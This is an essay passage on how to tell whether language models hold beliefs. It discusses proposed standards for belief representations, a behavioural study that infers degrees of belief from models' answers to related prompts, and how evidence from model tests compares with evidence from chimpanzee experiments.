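If a state's role is what makes it a belief, we need a way to tell beliefs from other information inside a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that whatever marks sentences as true inside the model should mostly mark true ones, at least on subjects the model ought to know about. This requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity, but meeting it isn't enough alone. One early probe correctly classified more than 80 per cent of simple sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. It had apparently found a feature that happened to correlate with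 truth in the original sentences.

Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and the denial of either should get the opposite one. But other features, such as being believed by most Westerners, may be nearly as coherent as truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires a model to represent truth in the same way for cities, numbers and plants, so that researchers can find its beliefs on a new subject. Some early results suggested that models don't meet this condition, because the pattern of activity that represented truth differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity partly for practical reasons. It seems doubtful as a condition for belief in general, since a baboon might keep track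 of rank in one way and fruit in another.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the mark when it answers. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers change the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark.

None of the conditions requires the concept of belief, so a model could meet them with only first-order states. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether any model meets them.

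### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied only what models do. They asked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its other answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

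Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking how likely an event was and others asking for a decision. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another might offer a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. If the event has probability p, this bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is again a third. A third version described missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies the same threshold. A model that consistently gave the event a probability of 40 per cent should therefore act in all three.

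The statistical model represents the degree of belief as a number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, it assumes that

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and a and b are constants for that prompt, with b positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the answers to some prompts and used it to predict the answers to others.

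For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model on two areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less predictable, and some were less likely to act when a prompt described the decision as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

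This is close to what Starzak and Newen looked for in animals, since the same information guides different choices when the aims change. But the result has a simpler possible explanation. A model might have learned a separate way of answering each kind of question, with each responding to the same symptoms in a patient's record. Its answers would then agree even if no single state produced them. Smolin and Wilder say their test concerns only prediction, and that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models have beliefs.

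It is also unclear what would hold the belief. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, differences in their reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities they then gave. So a belief may belong partly to a single conversation and partly to the model, which takes part in many conversations.

### The same test for an ape and a model

Suppose we give a language model a story about two boxes. It picks the box that rattles, then switches to the other when we add that someone has taken a stone out of the one it picked. The chimpanzees at Ngamba Island made a similar switch, but the model's answer is weaker evidence that it can reason about evidence.

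A success is stronger evidence of an ability when the subject would be less likely to succeed without it. To use invented numbers, suppose a chimpanzee with the ability would pass 80 per cent of the time and one without it 10 per cent of the time. A pass is then eight times as likely if the chimpanzee has the ability. A model with the ability might pass 95 per cent of the time, but one without it might still pass 70 per cent of the time, because people have written so many stories in which a noise turns out to have another cause. A pass is then less than 1.4 times as likely if the model has the ability. The model's training text may also include published descriptions of the experiment.

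An ape may fail a test because it is bored or dislikes the experimenter. There are fewer such explanations when a model fails after being trained on descriptions of thousands of similar situations. If it fails only when someone changes a small detail of a familiar story, its earlier successes probably depended on the story being familiar. Chimpanzees also have brains, as we do, and share a long evolutionary history with us, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has similar causes. A language model's answers resemble ours because its developers trained it on what people wrote.

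With models, researchers can make up for this problem by leaving a whole class of examples out of the training data, as they did with Othello, or by changing a model's internal states and observing the effects. Neither method is nearly as practical with a chimpanzee. Smolin and Wilder's test also suffers less from the problem than a single story does, because people have written plenty about how to bet but are unlikely to have written out 16 consistent answers for each of 500 patients.

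A better test would combine their method with the condition of use. Researchers could look for an internal state that seems to encode the model's estimate for one patient, change it, and see whether the stated probability, the bet and the decision about testing all shift together. If they did, separate habits would no longer explain the model's answers well. Anyone who credits rats with beliefs because they use information flexibly would then have little reason to deny that the model has something like a belief about the patient. Those who credit rats with beliefs because they see and smell the maze could accept the result but still doubt that the model has such a belief, because it has never encountered a patient.
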